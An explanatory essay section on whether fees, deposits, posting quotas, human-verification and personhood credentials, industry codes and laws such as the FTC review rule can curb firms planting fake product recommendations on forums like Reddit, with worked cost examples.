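A paywall does little to stop a firm from posting, since the firm only has to buy a subscription for each account. But it might help indirectly. A platform funded by subscriptions loses money when disappointed readers cancel, so it has more reason to remove planted posts than one funded by advertising.

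A paywall that also keeps out chatbots reduces what each planted post earns. In the example with four headphone makers, planting posts was profitable only because chatbots added $3 to what each post earned, so without chatbots all four firms would again choose not to plant them. But if the owner charges people to read and also sells the text to AI developers, the firms can still earn the $3.

### What a joining fee costs per post

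Suppose a site charges F to open an account, and a firm's account makes k posts before the site bans it. The fee costs the firm F/k per post. A $5 fee comes to 50 cents a post if the site bans the account after 10 posts, and half a cent if it does so after 1,000. If each post carries the same probability d of a ban, an account makes 1/d posts on average, and the fee works out to F × d per post. Halving the chance that a post gets a planted account banned therefore weakens the fee as much as halving the fee itself.

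Each of the 50 headphone makers in the earlier example would pay up to $4.60 to place a post, so a $5 fee per account would deter them only if the site banned each account after a single post. If an account lasted 46 comments, about the average in the Zurich experiment, the fee would have to be roughly $210 to deter them.

The same $5 fee affects other people quite differently. The figures here are invented.

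| Who wants to post | Posts per account | Fee per post | Value of a post to them | Do they pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk spammer | 1,000 | 0.5 cents | 0.1 cents | No |
| Regular member | 500 | 1 cent | 10 cents | Yes |
| Headphone maker | 10 | 50 cents | $5 | Yes |
| Owner of a broken pair | 1 | $5 | $1 | No |

The fee gets rid of bulk spammers, which saves the moderators a lot of work. It also turns away people who want to warn others that their headphones broke after a month. Suppose a forum gets 100 comments a week about which headphones to buy, with 60 from people who post once, 30 from regulars and 10 planted by firms. If all 60 one-time posters leave and everyone else stays, the planted share rises from 10% to 25%. If only half leave, it still rises to 14%.

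### Postage for email

Computer scientists had much the same argument about junk email. After one of them came back from a short holiday to 241 messages, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* that the sender's computer should have to solve a puzzle for each message. They preferred this to charging money, which would make a note between friends cost about as much as a stamp and might lead people to use email too little.

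One of the puzzles was to find a square root modulo a large prime p, meaning a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by p. Checking an answer takes one multiplication, but finding it takes about log p of them, or roughly 1,000 for a 1,024-bit prime. The puzzle depended on the message, the recipient and the time, so a spammer couldn't reuse an answer. If each puzzle took 10 seconds, someone writing to a friend would barely notice, but a single computer would need almost four months to send a million messages. Recipients could also exempt friends and mailing lists.

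In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be. They estimated that a spammer with 100 computers needed to earn about $2 a day from each to cover costs, including wages. Spammers had at times charged advertisers as much as 0.1 cents per email, so 2,000 emails a day would bring in $2. Limiting each computer to that number would require a puzzle that took 43 seconds per email. The average computer sent only about 60 legitimate emails a day, so this limit seems to leave ordinary users plenty of room, although spammers would buy faster machines than ordinary people own.

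But many spammers hijacked other people's computers instead of paying for their own. If they controlled a million machines, cutting spam to 1% of honest email would require puzzles that took nearly six minutes each. Laurie and Clayton checked the two limits against a day's records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Because people send email in bursts, the limits would have hindered 5% to 13% of honest senders. CircleID reports that Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines made the scheme unusable.

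CircleID also describes a reply by Liu and Camp, who combined the puzzles with a record of how each machine had behaved. They reasoned that a machine sending email for the first time has an over 95% chance of sending spam, so a system can reasonably demand more work from newcomers. A forum could similarly charge new accounts more, but on a headphone forum most of the newcomers paying would presumably be honest.

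Clayton's objection to postage applies even more strongly to planted posts. *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain* (Horsfall, 2018) quotes a message in which Clayton wrote that postage would only ever "freeze out low profit-margin spam". At the response rates of the time, an advertiser paying 0.1 cents per email needed to make about $33 on each sale. Some could, since a mortgage lead was worth $50. The planted comment in the headphone example earns its firm $5, which is 5,000 times the price of one of those emails.

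Charging money instead of requiring computation would at least prevent spammers from using other people's processors to meet the requirement, although they could still steal cards or accounts. In 2006, AOL and Yahoo planned to charge bulk senders for direct access to inboxes. The economist Marshall Van Alstyne told BU Today that this would probably reduce fraudulent email but might increase unsolicited advertising. Companies with real products to sell, such as a headphone maker, can afford the fee.

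### Deposits that honest posters get back

In *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006) favor a refundable deposit over a flat charge. They argue that a flat charge stops some messages that people would have welcomed and lets through unwanted ones whose senders can afford to pay. Under their "attention bond", a stranger who wants to email someone first deposits a sum the recipient has chosen, and the recipient can keep it if the message was a waste of time. Senders usually know whether they are sending junk, so the deposit deters those who expect to lose it.

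If the deposit is B and the sender loses it with probability q, a message costs the sender qB on average. Suppose B is $5, and recipients keep the deposit for half of all junk messages but only one in 50 honest ones. A junk message then costs $2.50 on average and an honest one 10 cents, whereas a flat fee would be the same for both.

This works less well on a forum, because a reader convinced by a planted recommendation may have no reason to object until the headphones arrive. If readers or moderators caught one planted comment in ten, the deposit would have to exceed $46 to outweigh the $4.60 a firm stands to gain from each comment. An honest member would then need $46 to post at all, and would lose an average of 46 cents per comment if the deposit were taken by mistake once in 100 comments. Loder and colleagues also acknowledge that recipients might misstate their preferences to collect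 money from senders. On a forum, a rival headphone maker would have reason to object to honest praise even if it received none of the deposit.

Levine (2008), in *Attention Bonds*, thought the scheme would create new frauds, such as tricking people into sending messages and then keeping their deposits. Banks would also have had to handle many tiny payments. Levine estimated that if even one email in 100 involved a deposit, there would be about a thousand times as many payments as PayPal handled at the time. Lim (2008), in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam*, returned to the problem of hijacked machines, since a spammer who controls someone else's computer could risk the owner's deposit instead of their own.

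A forum that already holds its members' payment details could avoid some of the banking problem. It could also take a single deposit when a member joins and keep it if the member is banned. For a firm that always ends up banned, the deposit is the same as a joining fee, but an honest member gets the money back on leaving.

### The dollar that X charged

X (formerly Twitter) tested a fee for new users in October 2023. According to X's *Not A Bot* (2023), new users in New Zealand and the Philippines had to verify a phone number and then pay about $1 a year before they could post, like or reply. Those who didn't pay could only read, watch videos and follow accounts. X told Fortune (2023) that the fee was meant to reduce spam and bots and was "not a profit driver".

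At that price, the fee adds about 2 cents to the cost of each of 46 planted comments. The Conversation pointed out that the trial covered only new accounts and only the browser version of X, so a spammer could presumably have used the mobile app. Existing users paid nothing, so a dealer in old accounts might have been able to charge more for them.

X said it looked forward to sharing the results "soon". That statement was still on its help page in July 2026, and X doesn't seem to have published them. Comparing the two countries with similar ones could have shown how many spammers paid and how many honest newcomers refused. It would have been harder to separate the effect of the dollar fee from that of the phone check.

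Elon Musk, X's owner, treated the idea as a success anyway. In April 2024, Quartz reported that he wanted new users to pay before posting, because AI could now pass "are you a bot" tests "with ease". Musk said people could wait three months instead of paying. MacRumors (2024) doubted that this would stop spammers, who could pay too. A three-month wait is also harder on someone who joins to ask about a fault in the headphones they bought that week than on a dealer who opens 1,000 accounts at once and sells them later.

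X has also sold verification through its Premium subscription, which includes a blue checkmark and cost $8 a month in 2023. A firm that posted 100 comments a month from such an account would pay 8 cents for each. MacRumors (2023) reported X's claim that subscriptions had "proven to be the main solution that works at scale" against bots and spam, but X sells the subscriptions, so its claim alone is weak evidence. In April 2024, X also began giving free Premium features, including the checkmark, to accounts with more than 2,500 paying followers, according to Fortune (2024). A checkmark could then mean that an account had paid or that it had many paying followers, but readers could not tell from it whether the account's owner was selling a product.

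Some forums have charged for much longer. MetaFilter introduced a one-off $5 fee for new members in 2004. Something Awful, a humour site with a large forum, has long charged about $10, and banned members can often return by paying F again. Both sites have lasted for more than 20 years, but their active moderators and fairly small, settled memberships would make planted posts easier to notice and less profitable even without a fee.

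Spammers reached Digg within hours after its invitation-only trial ended, which suggests that barriers to joining help keep them out. But the public launch also brought publicity and more readers, which may have attracted spammers too.

### Two papers a month

A site can also ration posts without charging for them. The research archive arXiv relies on volunteer moderators to reject unsuitable work. Submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that month's submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that the time it took to write a paper used to limit how many anyone could submit, but AI has made that limit doubtful. On 1 October 2026, arXiv therefore introduced a "stopgap" limit under which each person can submit at most two papers per calendar month and have at most three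 active submissions at a time.

arXiv had already tightened its rules several times. Gault (2026) reports that it had stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science, required new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and threatened to ban people for a year if they submitted AI slop. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small share of authors sent in many poor papers and took up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time.

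In October, the first month of the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of 2.8% a month over the previous two years. The cap didn't bring the total down that month, though a single month can't show what would have happened without it.

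A cap of two papers a month might not reduce submissions much. If 36,000 people submit one paper a month and 400 submit ten, the cap removes eight papers from each of the 400, or 3,200 out of 40,000. Three months of ordinary growth would cancel that 8% cut. Heavy submitters can also get around the cap, because it counts only the person who submits a paper and not the co-authors. On the blog In the Dark, telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to take turns. Five co-authors with ten joint papers can submit two each and stay within the cap.

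Total submissions are a poor measure of success, since arXiv wanted to share its moderators' time more fairly. If the 3,200 missing papers were mostly bad ones that took a long time to check, the moderators would notice the difference even while submissions rose. The number of support tickets or honest authors' waiting times would be a better measure.

Avasthi (2026), who used Claude to help write the criticism, argues that the cap mostly misses the people causing the problem. A paper mill, which produces papers in bulk, can rotate its submitters. A laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work has to hold one back. Rejected papers count towards the limit as well, so one moderator's decision can use up half of an author's monthly allowance. Avasthi would rather have arXiv use AI to check papers against their data and code.

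On a product forum, a quota would cap k, the number of posts a firm gets from each account. If each account could post twice a month and lasted five months, it could make at most 10 posts, so a $5 joining fee would cost a firm at least 50 cents a post. Without a fee, a firm that wanted 100 posts a month would need 50 accounts. At the 56 cents that one seller asked for an aged Reddit account, they would cost $28, or 28 cents a post in the first month and nothing after that. A quota therefore works only as well as the site can stop one firm from using 50 accounts, which is the purpose of identity checks. The quota would also most restrict the volunteers who answer several questions a day.

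### What a closed forum loses

Fees and deposits exclude poor people before they exclude firms. Levine noted that a $2 deposit would be a large part of a week's disposable income for someone at an internet café in Ghana or Nepal, who probably had no bank account to pay it from. Sites can charge less in poorer countries, as X's pricing allowed, but a firm may then open its accounts wherever the charge is lowest.

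People who can easily afford $5 may not think a comment is worth that much, or may not want to give a forum their card details. Loder and colleagues cite an experiment with paid email in which charging made people send fewer messages and choose them more carefully. Charges that rose with use reduced messages more than a flat fee for access. The aim with email was to reduce messages, but a forum depends on people who post without being paid.

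In Mayzlin's example, the reader started with an 80% chance of choosing the better product. Suppose a fee doubles the cost of planting but halves the number of honest posts. By the same formulas, the reader's chance falls to 73%. The cost of planting would have to quadruple to bring it back to 80%. Nobody knows how many honest posts a given fee would deter. The number probably differs a lot between a forum where people have friends and one they visit once.

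Members can also avoid both fees and spam by moving to a private, invitation-only chat group. They keep the advice of people they trust, but someone searching for "best headphones reddit" can no longer find it, and neither can a chatbot. The firms have good reason to stay where the public can see them. If a public thread had 90 honest comments and 10 planted ones, posting 50 of the honest ones in a private group instead would raise the planted share from 10% to 20%.

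Each group that makes its posts private gets nearly all the benefit, while everyone else who relied on those posts loses access to them. Honest communities therefore face a commons problem of their own, because leaving the public web can be sensible for each of them even if little besides advertising remains there.

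## Can checking that accounts are human stop it?

A quota of two posts a month hardly restricts a headphone maker that can open 50 accounts, and a ban does little if the company can open a new account the same day. Verifying that a human is behind each account could in principle solve both problems, but "human verification" covers several different checks, some of which would barely hinder the company.

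A check might show that a person is present, that a particular person holds the account, that they have no other account on the site, or what their name is.

| What the check establishes | A way to check it | Abuse it limits | Who can still plant posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person is present | Passkey or face check on a phone | Accounts that software runs alone | An employee who passes the check for 50 accounts in turn |
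| One particular person holds the account | Repeated checks for the same person | Sale and sharing of accounts | Someone who opens 50 accounts and keeps them all |
| The person has no other account | Personhood credential | Fake crowds, and returns after a ban | Fifty people working for a firm |
| The person's name | Government identity document | Impersonation, and hidden ties to a firm if somebody investigates | A named customer who takes money for praise |

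A personhood credential is a digital proof that an account belongs to a real person, designed not to reveal which person. Like the other checks, it doesn't show whether the praise is true or who wrote it.

World, a company that verifies people by scanning their irises, sells different kinds of proof separately. According to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026), Proof of Presence takes only a quick check on a phone. Proof of Human is meant to show that someone is a unique person, and requires a visit to one of the company's scanning devices, called Orbs. Proof of Attributes confirms details such as age or nationality from a government credential without revealing who the person is. A forum that accepted Proof of Presence would be much easier to fill with fake customers than one that required Proof of Human, though both could call their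 members verified.

### What a phone can prove

A passkey is a secret key on a phone or computer that replaces a password. Its owner unlocks it with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN, and the device signs in without sending the site a picture of the face. This shows that somebody unlocked the device, but one phone can hold passkeys for many accounts. The Zurich researchers had 34 accounts on Reddit. If a face check took a minute, one researcher could have passed it for every account in 34 minutes.

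Other common checks have the same weakness. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) points out that one person can get several phone numbers, email addresses or security keys, so these don't show that two accounts have different owners. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) explains that Privacy Pass, which lets some Apple users skip the puzzles that sites use against bots, confirms only that the device is genuine. The puzzles were never much of an obstacle to a firm with money. By 2010, people were solving them for as little as a dollar per thousand, and software can now solve them too.

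Fraudsters can pass a check that asks for a selfie with a driving licence by faking the picture with AI or, as Adler and colleagues note, by buying photos of real people holding their passports. The check also gives the site the member's name, face and address, when the site only needs to know that the member is a person.

### How a personhood credential works

Adler and colleagues drew on decades of research into anonymous credentials. Their proposal has two main requirements. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and nobody can use the credential to follow that person from site to site, even if the issuer and the sites share their records. One way to build it works like this for someone who wants to join a headphone forum:

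1. The person enrols with an issuer, which could be a government, a charity or a company. The issuer checks a passport, an iris or some other evidence to make sure it hasn't enrolled this person before.
2. The person's phone creates a private key and a matching public key. The private key stays secret, and the issuer adds the public key to its list of valid keys.
3. When the person joins the forum, the phone proves that it holds a private key matching one of the keys on the list, without revealing which. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.
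4. The phone combines the private key with the forum's name to make a code called a nullifier.

The nullifier can be written as

n = H(private key, forum)

where H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The same person always gets the same code on the headphone forum, so the forum can refuse a second account. If it bans someone, it keeps the code and can turn the person away next year, even if they have a new phone number and email address. A review site gets a different code from the same private key, so the two sites can't discover that they share a member by comparing codes.

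The proof hides a person among everyone else on the issuer's list, so it protects them well if the list has ten million people but poorly if it has only 40.

Lost phones are a harder problem. To protect privacy, an issuer can record that somebody has used a particular passport without recording which key that person received. But if the phone holding the key is lost, the issuer doesn't know which key to cancel. If it issues another, anyone can get two credentials by claiming to have lost a phone. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes, or credentials that expire quickly so a lost one soon becomes useless.

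A forum also has to decide how many accounts to allow each person. Someone might reasonably want to keep questions about an illness separate from posts about headphones. Adler and colleagues note that a site could give each person three verified accounts that other members can't connect. A firm would then get three accounts from each person it hired, so its number of accounts would still be limited by how many people it hired.

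### Who has a credential now

World had announced 6 million sign-ups by July 2024 and now says it has verified about 18 million people. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported in April that World was adding or expanding links with companies such as Zoom, Tinder and Shopify, but had struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up. Reddit has about 130 million daily users, so even if everyone World has verified used Reddit every day, requiring World's credential would shut out at least 86% of them.

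Checks based on government documents could reach more people. The Self app uses the chip in a passport or national identity card to prove that the holder is human without showing the document, and the app's developer advertises more than 15 million users. EU countries must offer their residents a free digital identity wallet by December 2026. Each wallet will hold a credential that the state issues once per person, which seems ideal for limiting how many accounts each person can open.

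The wallets can't yet enforce that limit, however. Porcelli explains that a wallet can create a separate pseudonym for each service, but its owner can delete that pseudonym and get another. The European Commission has discussed limiting pseudonyms, partly as a defence against troll farms, but the current technical design doesn't support this.

Porcelli proposes a system that could start sooner. An issuer would check a person's wallet and give the browser a limited number of anonymous tokens, and the browser would use one each time it started a session on a site. A token shows only that the issuer vouches for the visitor, so a site can't recognise someone it has already banned. This might help a site keep bots from reading its pages. Porcelli acknowledges that comments and votes also need a lasting pseudonym on each site.

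### Reddit's name tags

On 25 March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, published a policy titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)" (PPC Land, 2026). From 31 March, Reddit would put an "[App]" label on the profiles of accounts that use automation in permitted ways. Developers could register their bots, and Reddit would notify accounts it had identified as automated. Reddit also encouraged people to keep separate accounts for themselves and their bots (Help Net Security, *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*, 2026).

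Reddit would ask an account to prove that a human was behind it only if the account behaved suspiciously. According to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, Huffman said that such requests would be "rare" and that accounts that failed might be restricted. Reddit would start with passkeys and checks such as Apple's Face ID, and was considering World ID. It might have to check government ID in places with age-verification laws, such as the UK and Australia, though this was not its preferred method. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) quotes Huffman as saying that the aim is to confirm "there is a person behind the account, not who that ...".

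The policy therefore starts with the weakest of the four claims. It should hinder someone who runs thousands of accounts with software and can't attend to each one, but an agency with a few dozen accounts and an employee with a phone can pass.

Reddit also declined to ban AI-written posts across the site, leaving each forum to set its own rule. Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* reports that Reddit's announcement described its conversations as "always real (or at least, really creative writing)". A face check can't distinguish real conversation from creative writing, since it would pass both someone who owns a pair of headphones and a copywriter who has never worn them.

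Suspicious behaviour does not always mean that software is running an account. Graham and Carlon (2026), in *On the Internet no-one knows you're not a bot*, studied people on Reddit who post repetitively, some of them by hand. A human check would correctly clear someone who keeps repeating a joke, but would also clear a paid worker who keeps pasting the same recommendation.

Reddit doesn't seem to have published how many accounts it has challenged, how many failed or how many real members gave up. The 20% fall in exposure to spam that Reddit announced in July can't be used to judge the checks, because it covers January to March and the checks began only six days before that period ended. In November, Novaknown found that Reddit was still asking for proof only from accounts it already suspected. Novaknown didn't test whether the aged accounts then on sale could pass a check.

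Marketers adapted quickly. Foundation Inc's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on Bots* told brands that those with genuine employee accounts had "just got a structural advantage", and advised them to use more named employees. If those employees say whom they work for, readers know how much weight to give their praise, which is better than planted posts. If they don't, the firm is using people in place of bots, and those people can pass every check that an account is human.

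The AI systems that Reddit added in July to look for coordinated marketing can catch people as well as bots. In October, Reddit announced that reading the site would increasingly require an account. *Reddit Will Force Users to Log In Soon* (McKay, 2026) quotes Huffman's explanation that the best version of Reddit "requires personalization". Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026) reports that he also wanted to reduce unauthorised copying and automated traffic. Sarwar expected tests of the requirement in the following months (*Reddit will force everyone to log in*, 2026).

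Requiring people to log in doesn't establish any of the four claims, since anyone can buy a new Reddit account for a few cents. It may make the site harder for unlicensed chatbots to copy, which would reduce the audience for planted posts. But many people will also open accounts just to read, which may make a dealer's unused accounts harder to spot.

### Hiring a verified person

If Reddit required a personhood credential and allowed one account per person, a headphone maker could still pay someone to pass the check and hand their account to the firm's software. Adler and colleagues expect this to happen but argue that it would do less damage, because someone with a single account can't also pose as other users who agree.

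Limiting each person to one account per site is essential. Without that limit, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people would verify one account after another and pass each to a bot, much as workers already solve puzzles for bots. With the limit, each worker can sell only one account on each site.

There is little evidence on what people would charge to lend a forum account for months. Porcelli cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents offer people money for tasks that include credential fraud and getting around login checks, at a median of $25. The price of lending an account may differ from the price of a task, but $25 is about 45 times the 56 cents that one seller asked for an aged Reddit account, so it gives some idea of how much a credential might raise a firm's costs.

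A $25 cost spread over 46 comments, about the average for the Zurich accounts, comes to 54 cents per comment. Each of the 50 headphone makers would pay up to $4.60 to place a comment, so they would all keep planting comments unless the forum banned each account within five comments. The credential makes a ban last, but someone still has to detect the account first.

A credential is likely to do more against fake popularity than against a single planted comment, because fake popularity takes many accounts. At the prices Novaknown found, a comment from an aged account costs 20 cents and 20 upvotes cost 2 cents each, for a total of 60 cents. If each account needs a different person, the firm has to pay 21 people $25 each, or $525. Even if it can reuse them, the group would have to promote 115 comments worth $4.60 each before the firm made a profit. By then, the same 21 people would have voted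 together more than 100 times, a pattern that Reddit's software should easily detect.

A dealer could spread the cost over many clients. Someone who controlled 10,000 rented accounts could choose a different 20 for each comment, so no group stood out. This happened on a small scale at Idena, a system that gave people credentials if they passed a test at the same time as everyone else. Porcelli reports that its members fell into hidden pools, mostly run by "puppeteers" who at best paid them for the use of their keys. In May 2022, 23 operators held roughly two-fifths of Idena's accounts, and possibly more. Idena had only a few thousand members and its own cryptocurrency, so its credentials may have been unusually attractive to rent. But even though its test established that a person was present, the accounts did not stay independent.

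Permanent bans also do little to deter people who never use the site. A headphone enthusiast might refuse $25 for an account if it meant losing a favourite forum forever, but someone who has never heard of the forum loses nothing. After one site bans them, they can also rent out an account on another, because the credential prevents sites from linking the two accounts. This protects honest members from being tracked, but it also stops sites from warning one another about dishonest ones.

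*Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly concludes that limits based on credentials work only to the extent that people can't resell or share the credentials and automated agents can't generate them. Adler and colleagues suggest checking regularly that the original holder still has the credential, which would force a firm to keep paying its helpers, or at least to keep in touch with them. Porcelli describes two stronger deterrents that have only been proposed. One reveals a person's identity if they use a credential too many times in one place. The other lets whoever rents a credential steal the owner's secret key, which makes renting it out risky.

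Designers want to allow some sharing, though. Adler and colleagues list AI assistants that act for a verified person as a benefit of credentials, and World is discussing how people could lend their proofs to AI agents. A bot posting for a disabled member could then carry the same proof as one posting for a headphone maker. At worst, a "verified human" mark could make a planted comment more persuasive.

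Banning the person, not just the account, could matter much more to a company that wants to build a lasting presence. When Reddit removed OtterlyAI's four communities, the company lost 20 search rankings along with its posts and citations, and Tousseyn reports that Reddit restored nothing. The people behind such a campaign can now start again from new accounts, but if they were banned personally, the company would need new people as well.

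### Privacy, exclusion and the issuer

Adler and colleagues accept that a credential can't make anyone fully anonymous, because a site can still recognise people by their browser, their network address or what they write. They also acknowledge that people may say less if they fear someone could connect their posts to their name, even if the cryptography makes this impossible. Someone who wants to complain about an employer on a forum can't easily check that the cryptography works.

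If a state runs the issuer Porcelli proposes, it learns who has tokens and when they collect more, though not which sites they visit. It can also cancel someone's identity credential, which would stop them from getting new tokens. Adler and colleagues warn that a hostile government could silence critics by denying them credentials, or by making everyone distrust people without them.

World avoids relying on governments, but many civil liberties groups object to collecting any biometric data. Several countries have investigated or restricted World, although some later lifted their restrictions. Adler and colleagues reply that credentials don't have to use biometrics, and that issuers who do use them can encrypt the data and publish their scanner designs. They concede that publishing a design doesn't prove that a particular scanner follows it.

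Any requirement will also exclude some real people. Adler and colleagues cite a figure of about 850 million people without an official identity document, and others have no suitable phone. People can get an iris scan without a passport, but only if there is an Orb nearby. To address this, the designers mainly propose offering several kinds of credential and using them for extra features instead of basic access.

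If credentials are optional, people without one can still post and vote, but a headphone maker will use unverified accounts to do the same. A forum could compromise by letting everyone post but counting only verified members' votes. Someone without a passport could still warn others that the headphones broke after a month, while a firm would need real people to push its own comment to the top. But if few honest members verify, a small number of hired people could decide what everyone else sees.

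A lasting ban is also much worse for someone who didn't deserve it. Today, a member whom Reddit mistakes for a shill can open another account. If each person could have only one account, that member would be locked out for good unless Reddit reversed the ban. Adler and colleagues recommend clear rules that people can find in advance, but a forum would also need a reliable appeals process, which would take more of its moderators' time.

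An issuer that has enrolled 10 million people could also cheat by secretly creating 10,000 fake credentials. This would add only 0.1% to its total but give each of the 50 headphone makers 200 extra accounts. The forum couldn't tell the fake credentials from real ones, since the proofs are designed to look alike. Adler and colleagues propose outside audits, open software and a choice of issuers, so that no single organisation controls who counts as a person.

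How the issuer makes money also matters. World used to attract members with its own cryptocurrency. It is now winding down those rewards and relying on paid verification, according to The Defiant's *World Enters 'Phase 3,' Extends Proof of Human to AI Agents*. Its co-founder Sam Altman also runs OpenAI, whose models help make such checks seem necessary. Adler and Hitzig were at OpenAI when they wrote their proposal, in which they say they don't endorse World or any other system.

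Having several issuers weakens the limit on accounts. If a forum accepts credentials from five issuers and each gives one per person, someone who enrols with all of them can open five accounts, and a ban on one leaves the other four. A firm that wants 20 votes then needs four people instead of 20. A single issuer would make bans much harder to escape, but it could also decide who may speak on the forum.

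## Can agreements and laws hold firms back?

A site imposes fees and identity checks on everyone who posts. Firms could instead agree among themselves to stop planting posts. In the earlier example, each of the 50 headphone makers ends up $15.50 behind when all of them plant posts, so they would all gain if they all stopped.

An agreement could benefit its members even if not all 50 firms joined. A firm that stops planting posts gives up $4.50, the $5 it earned less the 50 cents it spent, but each post that any firm withholds saves it 40 cents of damage. If 12 firms stopped together, each would save $4.80 and come out 30 cents ahead. But the other 38 firms would save the same $4.80 while giving up nothing, and a member that secretly went back to planting would gain $4.10. A single extra post from an outsider would cost each member 40 cents, more than the 30 cents it had gained.

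Such an agreement lasts only if its members know who has joined, notice when one of them cheats, and can make cheating cost more than $4.10 a post. There must also be few outsiders, or at least outsiders who can't easily plant more comments. The fishers that Ostrom studied could often meet these conditions because a boat in the wrong place is easy to see, but a headphone maker can't see which of its rivals wrote a comment.

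### Codes and coalitions

Marketers have tried written codes. In the mid-2000s, the Word of Mouth Marketing Association, an American trade body, asked its members to be honest about whom they worked for, what they thought and who they were. In 2006, journalists discovered that a group backed by Walmart had paid for a blog about a couple driving across America and parking at Walmart stores. Edelman, the public relations firm behind the blog, belonged to the association, which put its membership under review. The association knew who its members were but had not found the breach itself. Its harshest penalty was expulsion, and an expelled firm could stay in business.

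Advertisers can also challenge one another before the National Advertising Division, an American self-regulatory body that can refer a company to the government if it refuses to take part or comply. According to National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026), companies have already brought challenges there over practices that US law on reviews now forbids. A headphone maker can use this process against a rival, but only once it has evidence.

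Amazon, Booking.com, Expedia, Glassdoor, Tripadvisor and Trustpilot founded the Coalition for Trusted Reviews in October 2023 to agree on common standards and share what they know about how sellers of fake reviews work. Its members hold account records that outsiders lack. But they are the sites that publish reviews, and the firms that plant fake ones have promised nothing. Neither Reddit nor Meta was a founder. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes black markets for reviews that operate openly, often through Facebook, which Meta owns. The coalition doesn't seem to have published figures showing whether fake reviews on its members' sites have declined.

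### What the law forbids

A law binds firms that would never join a coalition. By December 2026, several laws covered at least part of the problem.

| Law | What it forbids or requires | Who is liable | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on reviews and testimonials | Bans fake reviews and testimonials, and trade in fake followers, likes and similar signs of influence | Firms, agencies and brokers, but not sites that merely host reviews | $53,088 per violation |
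| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act | Bans fake reviews and hidden payment for reviews | Firms, and businesses that publish reviews without reasonable checks | 10% of global turnover |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Bans false reviews and endorsements, and posing as a consumer | Firms | Set nationally, but at least 4% of turnover in coordinated cross-border cases |
| EU AI Act | Requires chatbots to be identifiable, AI output to carry hidden marks, and some of it to carry visible labels | AI developers and professional users | €15 million or 3% of global turnover |
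| California bot law | Bans using an undisclosed bot to deceive people into buying or voting | Whoever uses the bot, but not the platform | $2,500 per violation, under a separate state law |

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, issued the first of these, the *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024). The rule took effect on 21 October 2024. It prohibits businesses from writing, creating or selling a review or testimonial that misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or their experience with it. A business that buys such a review or testimonial is liable if it knew or should have known it was false.

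A "consumer review" has to appear on a site at least partly dedicated to reviews, and a headphone forum may or may not qualify. A "testimonial" is any promotional message that people are likely to take for a customer's own experience. A planted comment about a pair of headphones lasting four years fits the definition of a testimonial well, wherever it appears.

Other planted posts are harder to classify. According to FTC staff guidance, the ban on false reviews and testimonials covers false experiences, not false opinions. If a firm pays someone who owns its headphones to say on a forum that they like them, the ban might not apply, although hiding the payment could still break the FTC's general law against deception. It is also unclear whether the rule covers bought upvotes. It bans fake signs of an individual's or company's influence on social media, including likes and comments, but votes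 on one anonymous comment may be a weak sign of anyone's influence.

The rule doesn't make Reddit itself responsible, since a site that only hosts reviews doesn't have to investigate them. Ordinary consumers can't be liable for what they write. A headphone maker cheated by a rival can't sue under the rule either, though it may be able to sue under older false advertising laws.

### The cases so far

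For more than a year the FTC brought no public case under the rule. Its first visible step was to send warning letters to ten companies it didn't name on 22 December 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*.

In April 2026, the FTC accused TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly make children taller, of filling its website with several thousand five-star reviews written by its own employees. TruHeight also allegedly used bots with fake profiles to post software-generated comments on its Facebook and Instagram pages, which is probably the closest any of these cases comes to planted posts on a forum. The final order set a $4 million judgment, but the FTC announced that TruHeight and its two owners will pay only $750,000 because they couldn't afford the rest.

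In May, the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service. Olshan's *DOJ and Illinois AG Target Alleged "Fake Local" Lead Generation Scheme* reports that the company allegedly created more than 15,000 profiles of repair businesses that didn't exist. When real customers left one-star reviews, the company diluted them with fake five-star ones, according to the FTC. The Justice Department is seeking civil penalties and compensation for customers.

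Two more cases followed in October. Newsroom America reported that a federal court halted Digital Forensics Corporation, which the FTC accuses of using deceptive reviews and false promises to take money from people seeking help with sextortion. The FTC (2026) also sued the operators of an alleged government impersonation scheme, partly over fake reviews.

In each of these cases, the fake reviews supported another alleged deception, such as a useless supplement or a repair shop that didn't exist. A company that sells decent headphones and posts fake reviews of them hasn't been an obvious target.

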